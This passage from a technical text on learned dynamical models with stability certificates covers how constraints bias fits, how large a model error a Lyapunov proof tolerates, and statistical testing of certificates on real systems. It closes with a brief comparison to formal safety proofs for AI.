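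All the models in the table are stable and were fitted to the same data, so most of the extra error comes from how a method imposes stability rather than from stability itself. For the steam models with 10 state variables, constraint generation and Lacy and Bernstein's second method both give a largest eigenvalue of 1.000, but one method's error is twelve times the other's. Checking only the largest eigenvalue, which determines the model's slowest motion, would therefore miss the distortion.

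The table gives errors on the training data, where ordinary least squares has the lowest error by definition, so even the 45.2% could come from removing overfitting. The least-squares model was unstable for both videos, and the contrast of the images rose dramatically over a generated sequence of 1,000 frames. Lacy and Bernstein's first method gave stable sequences, but the states lost much of their movement. With constraint generation, the states kept most of their movement and the steam looked more natural, though Siddiqi and colleagues judged the appearance by eye and saw little difference for the fountain.

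### Lost resonances

Umenberger and Manchester measured the bias on forty randomly generated linear systems with eight state variables each. They excited each system with white noise for 400 time steps, then fitted eight-state models using Lacy and Bernstein's second method and their own, both of which guarantee stability. They repeated this eight times per system over four noise levels. Their own method had the lower error on validation data in 86% of trials.

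They then modelled a flexible beam made of four links, which also has eight state variables and vibrates strongly at several frequencies. Lacy and Bernstein's method moved the poles considerably toward the centre of the unit circle, and the resulting damped model missed the resonant peaks. The other method kept the poles much closer to the true ones, and its model reproduced the peaks. An engineer using the damped model to design a positioning system for the beam would not know which frequencies to avoid.

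Real systems usually have more state variables than their models, so Umenberger and Manchester repeated the test on a six-link beam with twelve state variables, still using models with eight. A model of that size can represent four resonances. Their model captured four of the beam's six resonant peaks and passed smoothly through the other two. Lacy and Bernstein's method again failed to capture the resonance.

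The remedy was to change the objective and keep the guarantee. Umenberger and Manchester's method aims at the simulation error, which is the error in the outputs when the model runs from the first state to the last using only the recorded inputs. A pole at 0.95 instead of 0.99 makes this error large. Minimising it directly is difficult because it has many local minima, so the method minimises a convex upper bound instead:

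1. Write the model as e(x_{t+1}) = f(x_t, u_t), where e is an invertible function that the method also learns. In this form, the stability condition is convex in the model's parameters and the certificate's matrix P together.
2. Insert the estimated states and compute how far each step is from satisfying the equation.
3. Use a linear approximation to describe how these one-step errors carry over into later states.
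4. Replace the exact carry-over equation by a penalty for violating it, and take the worst case over all deviations of the state. This gives the upper bound, a technique called Lagrangian relaxation.

The bound is finite for every model that satisfies the stability condition. It can reach zero if the data are noiseless and the real system belongs to the model class. For linear systems, step 3 is exact and the stability condition excludes no stable model. With 8 state variables and 400 time steps, a general-purpose solver took about two hours to minimise the bound, compared with 35 seconds for Umenberger and Manchester's specialised algorithm.

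The experiment compares two constrained methods, so it doesn't show how an unconstrained twin would have performed. Part of the baseline's bias may come from one-step fitting. If the states contain measurement noise whose standard deviation is a fifth of the signal's, ordinary least squares estimates a coefficient of 0.99 as about 0.95, even without a stability condition. An unconstrained network trained on one-step predictions has the same problem. If both a constrained model and its twin settle too fast, the condition is probably not the reason.

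For a neural model, the corresponding remedy is to train on predictions over many steps. Scandella, Bin and Parisini (2024) point out that this makes the optimisation non-convex, that the engineer has to fix the number of steps in advance, and that good accuracy over those steps does not guarantee stability beyond them. Building in the stability condition solves the last of these problems, so the two techniques work well together.

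### Better predictions on new data

Umenberger and Manchester also found that a stability constraint can act as regularisation, keeping a flexible model from fitting the noise. They generated 30 noisy training sets by simulating two masses connected by springs that stiffen as they stretch. They fitted polynomial models of increasing size to each set and tested the models on new data. The two largest had 271 and 1,785 parameters, for only 2,000 data points.

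With the stability constraint and the bound on simulation error, the error on new data kept falling as the models grew, and the 30 models of each size differed little. Fitting the same polynomials to one-step errors, without the constraint or the bound, gave erratic results. The largest of these models had a lower median error than the smallest, but varied far more from one training set to the next. The two groups differ in both the constraint and the objective, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

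They also compared their method with standard models that predict the next output from past inputs and outputs. When they simulated the polynomial versions, 73% diverged. The remaining 27% had the lowest median error in the comparison, but Umenberger and Manchester dismiss this figure because more than half of all the polynomial models had infinite error.

On data from a pair of connected water tanks, the stable model's normalised error was 0.00032 on the training data and 0.0025 on new data. The best standard model's errors were 0.00036 and 0.0049. The training errors are similar, but the stable model's error on new data is about half as large. This comparison uses one pair of recordings, and the models have different structures, so it only suggests that the constraint helped.

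Scandella and colleagues come closer to a proper twin comparison by training models with and without stability conditions on the same data, which they repeated 501 times. The models are kernel predictors, which predict the next output from how similar the current situation is to recorded ones. The main test system was the potassium channel in Hodgkin and Huxley's model of a neuron, with 201 samples for training and 5,001 for testing. The strongest condition, incremental input-to-state stability, limits how far two runs with the same input can drift apart. The limit depends on the largest one-step error, so small errors cannot accumulate indefinitely.

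This condition slightly worsened the one-step predictions, but in long simulations it kept the error at the same order of magnitude as the one-step error. The unconstrained models had a much larger simulation error, and Scandella and colleagues call them unsuitable for simulation. A weaker condition improved the simulations with almost no loss of one-step accuracy. On two other systems, which satisfied the imposed condition by design, the constrained and unconstrained models performed about equally well in both one-step prediction and simulation.

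As in the quadrotor experiment, an engineer who chose a model by its one-step error would reject the better one. Scandella and colleagues caution that their conditions can be conservative and become more restrictive as the model uses more past values. Their examples use only two past outputs, so models that use more might lose more accuracy.

### A protocol

The following tests help find the cause of a poor fit. They use data the engineer already has but require training the model several times.

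The distortion can be measured by comparing the constrained model with a separately trained unconstrained one. Both should have the same kind of nominal network, training data, loss and amount of tuning. Each needs to be trained from several random initialisations, because a difference smaller than the variation between runs is weak evidence of distortion. The constrained model's own nominal network cannot serve as the unconstrained model.

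**The comparison should cover long rollouts as well as one-step errors.** They should start from states in held-out recordings and last for several of the system's slowest time constants. As in the eight-link pendulum test, late errors are weak evidence, so the engineer should report the error during the approach to equilibrium separately. For a vibrating system, the frequency and decay rate are more informative than an average error. The engineer should also report the share of runs that diverged, since dropping them makes an unstable twin look better than it is.

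**Record where and how strongly the projection acts.** A map of the states where the correction is active shows where the condition could matter. The size of the correction is unreliable, because the projection cancels the nominal output's component along ∇V. A better measure uses the recorded velocity dx/dt:

e = (∇V·(dx/dt) + αV) / ‖∇V‖.

If e is positive, the measurement lies outside the permitted half-space by that distance. The engineer should average the signed values of e over neighbouring states, because setting negative values to zero first would make noise look like a conflict. For example, if the real system is exactly on the boundary and the noise in e has a standard deviation of 0.1, setting negative values to zero gives an average of 0.04. The signed average of 100 records is zero, give or take 0.01. Training adapts V to the training data, so this test should also use held-out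 records.

The engineer retrains the model with several values of α, down to nearly zero, and plots the extra error over the twin. For dx/dt = −0.5x with V = x², the extra error at x = 1 is (α − 1)/2 above α = 1 and zero below, so the plot has a kink at α = 1, the fastest rate this V permits. If the extra error instead levels off above zero when α is close to zero, as it did for the cubic system at x = 1.2, the engineer should repeat the test with a more flexible V.

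To vary the amount of data, the engineer trains both models on a sixteenth, a quarter and all of the recordings, choosing subsets that cover the same states. In the clipping example, which shows what to expect, quadrupling the data roughly halves the standard error s. The table gives the average amount by which clipping at 1 lowers the estimate and, in brackets, the share of estimates that clipping changes.

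| Standard error s | Real a = 0.98 | Real a = 1 | Real a = 1.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0079 (31%) | 0.0160 (50%) | 0.0279 (69%) |
| 0.02 | 0.0017 (16%) | 0.0080 (50%) | 0.0217 (84%) |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 (2%) | 0.0040 (50%) | 0.0201 (98%) |
| 0.005 | 0.0000 (0%) | 0.0020 (50%) | 0.0200 (100%) |

With little data, clipping is common for both the stable and the unstable system, so the two look fairly similar. As the data grow, the correction disappears for the stable system (a = 0.98) and settles at 0.02 for the unstable one (a = 1.02), which is the amount by which the real system violates the condition. If the real system lies on the boundary, clipping changes half of the estimates regardless of the amount of data, but the changes shrink as the data grow. The size of the correction is therefore a better guide than its frequency to whether the real system violates the condition.

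As the data grow, random errors average out and the unconstrained estimate approaches the real velocity. If the condition permits that velocity, the correction shrinks toward zero. A correction that persists therefore points to a false condition or an unsuitable V. The condition can also be false because α is too high for the chosen V, and the α sweep identifies that case.

| Result of the tests | Likely cause |
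|---|---|
| Higher error on training data, equal or lower error on held-out rollouts | The constraint is suppressing noise |
| Similar one-step errors, but only the constrained model settles too fast | α is too high, or the objective favours stability |
| The twin also settles too fast | Measurement noise or one-step training |
| The extra error disappears at a lower α | α was too high |
| It remains at low α but disappears with a more flexible V | V had the wrong shape |
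| It remains in one region despite low α, a flexible V and more data | The property is probably false there |
| It shrinks steadily as the data grow | Noise |

Other faults can produce a persistent correction. Recorded velocities are often calculated as differences between smoothed positions, and smoothing can shift them by an amount that more data of the same kind won't reduce. Gradient descent may have stopped at a poor solution, in which case other initialisations should give different corrections at the same states. The objective may reward stability, as in Lacy and Bernstein's second method. An engineer can test for the last two faults by training the constrained model on data from a known system that satisfies the condition for some V the network can represent. If the correction persists, the training procedure is causing it.

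## Testing whether the proof holds for the real system

A velocity error can be too small to matter in a comparison with the unconstrained twin and still determine whether the machine eventually settles or drifts away. We can work out how small the error has to be from the residual r = f* − f.

### How large an error the proof tolerates

The residual changes dV/dt by ∇V·r, which is at most ‖∇V‖‖r‖, its value when the residual points straight up the slope of V. Along the real system, therefore,

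dV/dt ≤ −αV + ‖∇V‖‖r‖,

and V decreases wherever ‖r‖ is below αV/‖∇V‖. That quantity is the margin, the size of error that the proof can absorb at a state whatever the error's direction.

With V = ‖x‖² and α = 0.5, the gradient has length 2‖x‖, so the margin is 0.25‖x‖. If ‖r‖ is at most 0.05 everywhere, V must decrease at every distance above 0.2 from the equilibrium. A real trajectory that starts at distance 1 is then within 0.2 + 0.8e^(−0.25t) of the equilibrium at time t, which is 0.27 after 10 time units. The guarantee therefore weakens from convergence to the equilibrium to convergence to a neighbourhood of it, and the bound doesn't show whether the trajectory ever gets closer than 0.2.

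Some real systems stop at that distance. If the model is dx/dt = −0.25x and the real system is dx/dt = −0.25x + 0.05, the model settles at x = 0 and the real system at x = 0.2. A constant load that the model leaves out could have this effect.

The neighbourhood can be larger if the level sets of V are elongated. With V = x₁² + 8x₂² and the same α and residual, V may fail to decrease at points on the x₂ axis up to 0.2 from the origin, and V is 0.32 at that distance. The proof then confines the state only to the set {V ≤ 0.32}, which extends to 0.57 along the x₁ axis.

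The real system can converge to the exact point only if the residual is zero there. If ‖r‖ is at most k‖x‖ with k below 0.25, V = ‖x‖² still falls exponentially, at a rate of at least α − 2k. But this requires the real resting point to match the one built into the model exactly.

Barrier function guarantees tolerate less model error. Along the real system, dh/dt ≥ −γh − ‖∇h‖‖r‖, where r is the residual. On the boundary h is zero, so the condition leaves no margin for the residual. Where the projection has made the model's velocity tangent to the boundary, any outward residual takes the real system across. For the disc of radius 1, with γ = 1 and ‖r‖ at most 0.05, the real state can get as far as radius 1.05, and this limit holds only if the model also satisfies the condition slightly outside the disc. To keep the real system within radius 1, an engineer can build the model for a disc of radius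 0.94.

### Why a small error at the data points is not enough

The proof must hold at every state a trajectory visits, so the residual has to stay below the margin throughout a region, including at unrecorded states. The region also has to contain a whole level set {V ≤ c}, or the trajectory could leave it before V has fallen. Training error is an average over recorded states, so if the cubic system is recorded only between −0.8 and 0.8, the error can be zero even though the residual at x = 1.2 is at least 0.83 and the margin there is 0.30.

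Bounding the residual between records requires an assumption about how fast it can change. Suppose it changes by at most L times the distance between two states, and every state lies within δ of a record. The residual is then at most the largest recorded one plus Lδ. If the engineer accepts a neighbourhood of radius 0.4, the residual can be as large as 0.1, so with a largest recorded residual of 0.05 and L equal to 1, δ can be at most 0.05. Placing records that close to every state takes 29 × 29 = 841 records for a square from −1 to 1, and about 10²² for the corresponding cube in twelve dimensions. L is also a guess, because the records can miss a sharp change, such as a joint hitting its end stop.

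This is probably why much recent work avoids the residual. In *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) distinguish methods that first identify a model from methods that prove a property directly from recordings. They concentrate on direct methods, and write that the mismatch between an identified model and the true dynamics "remains difficult to quantify" despite active research. Direct methods also have to generalize from finite data to unseen states. Samari and colleagues sort the available guarantees into those that are statistical, those that use a Lipschitz constant (as Strong and colleagues do for barrier functions), and those that exploit known structure, such as monotonicity.

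Raising α widens the margin, and it doesn't make the predictions worse as long as the real system reduces V that fast. Beyond that point, the residual grows too and cancels the gain. For dx/dt = −0.5x and V = x², raising α from 1 to 2 doubles the margin from 0.5|x| to |x|, but the model must now return −x, so the residual grows from zero to 0.5|x|. The margin exceeds the residual by 0.5|x| in both cases, but the predictions are worse with α = 2.

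The same cancellation happens wherever the projection is active. There ∇V·f equals −αV exactly, so ∇V·r equals ∇V·f* + αV, and the requirement ∇V·r < αV reduces to ∇V·f* < 0. This means that V must decrease along the real system, a condition that doesn't depend on α or the model, which suggests testing V directly.

### A stable model of an unstable system

*An L-BFGS-B approach for linear and nonlinear system identification* (Bemporad, 2024) gives a small example of how little we can learn from a good fit. Bemporad simulated a slightly unstable linear system with three state variables and eigenvalues of 1.0001, 0.9 and 0.7. He fitted a linear model to 1,000 noisy steps, penalizing it when the largest singular value of its matrix exceeded about 0.9995, and tested it on another 1,000 steps.

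As intended, the penalty produced a stable model, whose eigenvalues are 0.99997, 0.929 and 0.579, all below 1. When run from its initial state using only the recorded inputs, the model explains 92.3% of the output variance in the training data and 91.4% in the test data. The table shows how a state component that starts at 1 decays under the largest eigenvalue, with no input or noise.

| Steps | Real system | Model |
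|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.11 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.73 |
| 100,000 | 22,000 | 0.04 |

By the end of the 1,000-step test, the unstable component and the stable one differ by 14%, which noise and the response to the input can easily hide. Over 100,000 steps, the unstable component grows 22,000-fold and the stable one shrinks to 4% of its starting size. If the system produced ten readings a second, the test would last 100 seconds, and the unstable component would need almost 12 minutes to double.

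If we know the true equations, we can find the problem immediately by checking the residual bound. In this component, the model's next state is wrong by 0.00013x, or about a hundredth of a percent of the state, which is about four times the margin of 0.00003x.

The fitted eigenvalue of 0.99997 hints at the conflict. It is above the level where the penalty begins, so fitting the data must have pushed the estimate into the penalised range. But Bemporad reports no fit without the penalty, so it is unclear whether a model fitted without it on the same 1,000 steps would have been unstable.

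### Fresh trajectories, without the model

Before the test, the engineer should fix V, the rate α, the region, the neighbourhood of the equilibrium to leave out, and the way of choosing starting states. Adjusting any of these after seeing the results would make the test easier to pass. The engineer then runs the machine from new starting states and checks, along each recording, whether

V(x(t + Δ)) ≤ e^(−αΔ)V(x(t)).

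This uses measured states and V. It does not use the learned dynamics, and it avoids calculating velocities from noisy positions.

A longer interval Δ makes the fall in V easier to distinguish from noise, but it can hide a brief rise. Suppose V = ‖x‖², α = 0.5, the state is at distance 1 from the origin, and each coordinate has measurement noise of 0.01. At 50 readings a second, V should fall by 0.01 between readings, but the noise in the difference is about 0.028. Over half a second, V should fall by 0.22, about eight times the noise.

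If V falls more slowly than α requires, the machine does not meet the model's decay rate but may still be stable. If V rises at some state, it does not certify the machine there, though another function might. Samari and colleagues describe a weaker certificate for safety, the k-inductive barrier certificate, which allows up to k − 1 small increases as long as there is no net increase over every k steps. An engineer who sees short, bounded rises in V could try a similar condition before giving up on proving the property.

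If the model uses an internal state instead of measured quantities, evaluating V on the machine requires running part of the model. The test then has to use measured quantities, for example by checking whether the output settles within a stated band in a stated time.

### What 1,000 runs without a violation support

Each trajectory counts as one sample, because readings 20 milliseconds apart are almost the same state. So 1,000 trajectories of 400 readings give 1,000 independent samples, not 400,000. A trajectory counts as a violation if the condition fails anywhere along it.

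If a share p of starting states leads to a violation, 1,000 independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% at p = 0.003. So 1,000 runs without a violation show, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below about 0.3%. There could still be 30 violations in the next 10,000 runs, which may be acceptable for a laboratory pendulum but not for a power grid.

The bound also holds only for starting states drawn in the same way as the test states. For example, in *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020) learned a V for a simulated damped pendulum from 1,000 trajectories, without fitting a dynamics model. They drew the starting angle and angular velocity uniformly between −2 and 2. They then tested V on another 1,000 trajectories drawn the same way, and repeated the experiment 30 times. The median upper limit on the violation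 rate was 0.459% at 99% confidence, which is the limit for a test set with no violations.

Boffi and colleagues also checked the condition on a grid of 40,000 states with angular velocities up to 4 in either direction. V violated it at a median of 1.5% of those states, and at 3.7% or more in the worst tenth of the repetitions. They explain that the grid includes states that trajectories from the sampled square never reach. The statistical bound doesn't cover those states, so it would be wrong to read "below 0.459%" as a property of the pendulum itself.

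### Near the edge, and for longer

Tests that draw starting states uniformly from the whole region can easily miss a thin band of bad ones. Suppose training places the edge of the cubic system's region of attraction at 1.002, when it is really at 1. Only 0.2% of uniformly drawn states fall between the two edges, so there is a 14% chance that 1,000 runs all miss that strip. If the engineer instead draws from distances between 0.99 and 1.002, a sixth of the runs start in the strip, and the chance that 20 runs all miss it is under 3%.

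The second test is therefore a deliberate search for violations. Good places to look are the outer level sets of V, states with few recordings nearby, and states where the projection is active. On a physical machine, it is sensible to start well inside the region and move outward in steps, stopping when V begins to rise. The results don't improve the 0.3% bound, because the engineer chose these states for being difficult. A single violation is enough to show that the proof doesn't hold for the real system, but if the search finds none, the engineer can conclude only that this search found none.

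Formal verification tools can't replace this step. Drgoňa and colleagues describe three families of them: reachability analysis, which computes sets that contain every state a system can reach; optimisation methods, which search for counterexamples; and sampling methods, which run the system many times. The first two need equations, so with a learned model they verify the model rather than the real system. Sampling also works when parts of the system are unknown. But when used to check that trajectories never leave a set, it usually shows only that at least a certain share of the set's volume is safe. Proving that the whole set is safe is much harder.

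If a test reveals a violation, Li and Mitrai suggest either generating new data and solving the training problem again, or adding a constraint that excludes the failed certificate V and searching for another. Either way, the old test set has influenced the choice of V, so the new V needs a fresh test set.

Long trials come last because they are the slowest. The longer the trial, the slower the growth it can reveal. If the engineer would notice a component doubling, passing a trial of N steps rules out growth faster than about 0.7/N per step. For 1,000 steps that limit is 0.0007, so Bemporad's system, which grows at 0.0001 per step, would pass, but it would fail a trial of 10,000 steps. A trial can also only reveal growth in a component that is nonzero at the start or excited during the run.

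Long trials can also catch changes in f* itself, which no residual bound from old data covers. Bearings wear, batteries age, and motors warm up as they run. Drgoňa and colleagues list validation with real hardware among the steps still needed between theoretical guarantees and deployment.

### Certificates learned from trajectories

V can be learned from recordings as well as tested on them. Boffi and colleagues search for a V that satisfies the Lyapunov condition by a margin along all n training trajectories. They prove that the share of new trajectories that violate the condition is then at most roughly proportional to k/n, where k is the number of parameters in V. The theorem applies to the real system if the trajectories are noiseless, independent and confined to a bounded set.

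They also convert this share into a statement about every state. If the violating starting states fill only a small volume, they cannot contain a large ball, so every start has a non-violating one nearby. If trajectories that start close together also stay close together, V must nearly decrease along the trajectory from any start, because it decreases along the one from the nearby non-violating start. V therefore decreases everywhere except in a ball around the equilibrium and at starts very close to the edge of the sampled set.

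The argument weakens quickly as the number of state variables grows. A violating share of 0.3% could contain a disc of radius at most 0.055 within a disc of radius 1, but a ball of radius 0.62 within a twelve-dimensional ball of radius 1. Boffi and colleagues point out that the number of trajectories needed grows exponentially with the dimension, and that this is unavoidable without further structure. The theorem also assumes that the real system's trajectories stay close, which is a stronger stability property than the one V is meant to establish. The theorem therefore shows how good a learned V is for a system already known to be well behaved, but not that an unknown system is stable.

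Their largest experiment simulated a four-legged robot with 16 state variables recovering from random pushes. The controller left an error of about 0.2 in the final posture, so they could not require convergence to a point. They instead required V(next) ≤ 0.945V + 0.025, which only guarantees that V falls to about 0.45. For their form of V, that allows a posture error of up to 0.67. They used 50,000 trajectories for training and 10,000 for testing, and the median upper limit on the violation rate was 1.11%.

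Running fifty thousand pushes is easy in a simulator but impractical on a real robot. *Data-Driven Stochastic Control* (2025) describes collecting many independent trajectories as "costly or infeasible" in practical settings. One alternative is to use a single trajectory with a persistently exciting input, but existing methods of this kind mostly cover disturbances that are unknown but bounded.

Shen, Kim and Sloth (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control*, build on the approach of Boffi and colleagues and apply it to a UR5e, an industrial robot arm. They want to keep the arm away from obstacles without a model of its dynamics, and for this they need to know how fast its built-in controller removes errors in velocity. Their method works as follows:

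1. Train a network to produce a quadratic V from recorded tracking errors, for a chosen decay rate λ.
2. Repeat with higher or lower λ, halving the interval each time, to find the largest rate for which training succeeds.
3. Find the smallest ε such that dV/dt ≤ −λV + ε on all the recordings.
4. Test this inequality on new trajectories and compute an upper limit on the violation rate.
5. Shrink the arm's safe set by an amount proportional to ε.

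The inequality in the third step has the same form as the residual bound, with ε in place of ‖∇V‖‖r‖, but it comes from recordings of the arm. On a linear test system with known equations, the method estimated a rate of 1.5 from ten trajectories, and the true equations confirm that the learned V achieves it. Shen and colleagues call this the maximal rate, but a quadratic V exists for any rate below 2, so 1.5 is an underestimate, which is safer here than an overestimate. They report that the method kept the real arm safe in an obstacle-avoidance task.

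Their statistical bound is much looser than necessary. They add √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) to the observed share of test runs with a violation, where m is the number of runs and 1 − δ the confidence. For 1,000 runs without a violation, this gives an upper bound of 3.9% on the violation rate at 95% confidence, while calculating the bound directly gives 0.3%. Reaching 0.3% with their formula would take about 166,000 runs without a violation.

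They also state that the arm is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, which does not follow from the bound. δ is the chance that the test runs were misleading, and even if they weren't, a share of the trajectories up to the computed limit may still violate the inequality. The figures above support only 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 3.9%, which is much weaker than a 95% chance that the arm is always safe.

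More recent work still proposes a certificate and checks it in separate steps. *RKHS method for computing Koopman-based Lyapunov functions* (2026) constructs a candidate V from approximate eigenfunctions of the Koopman operator, which describes a nonlinear system by a linear rule for how functions of its state evolve. It then validates the candidate by scenario optimisation, which imposes a condition on a random sample of cases instead of on all of the infinitely many. The version it uses does not require the problem to be convex. As with the pendulum, the result depends on the distribution from which the sample is drawn.

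### The same dispute about AI systems

There is a similar argument about safety proofs for AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings; a specification of acceptable effects; and a verifier that proves that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such proofs can at best cover rough approximations of the physical world over short periods. The proposal partly answers this by allowing the world model to represent its own uncertainty, so that a proof can cover a range of possible worlds, much like proving that V decreases for every residual up to 0.05. For this to be a full answer, someone must show that the actual world lies within the range,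 which was hard even for a pendulum. It looks far harder for a system that acts among people, where nobody can draw 1,000 independent starting states.

### Wording the claim

The proof behind the phrase "provably stable" covers only the learned dynamics, as Betteti and colleagues say about their own certificates, but the phrase leaves this out. The wordings below are the strongest that each kind of evidence supports.

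| Evidence | Supportable claim |
|---|---|
| The architecture's theorem | The learned model converges to the origin from every state |
| A proven limit of 0.05 on the residual throughout a region, with V = ‖x‖² and α = 0.5 | From any level set of V inside that region, the real system approaches to within 0.2 of the origin |
| 1,000 independent runs, no violation | With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.3% of starts drawn in this way lead to a violation during a run of this length |
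| A search near the edge, no violation | The search found no counterexample |
| A trial of N steps, no visible growth | No excited component grows faster than about 0.7/N per step under the tested conditions |

For a pendulum rig, a complete statement might read: "The construction guarantees global stability for the model but not for the rig. In all 1,000 runs of 60 seconds, from starting states drawn uniformly from {V ≤ 1}, V fell at a rate of at least 0.5 until the state was within 0.2 of rest. With 95% confidence, this fails for fewer than 0.3% of such starts. We tested one rig, with one load, at room temperature."
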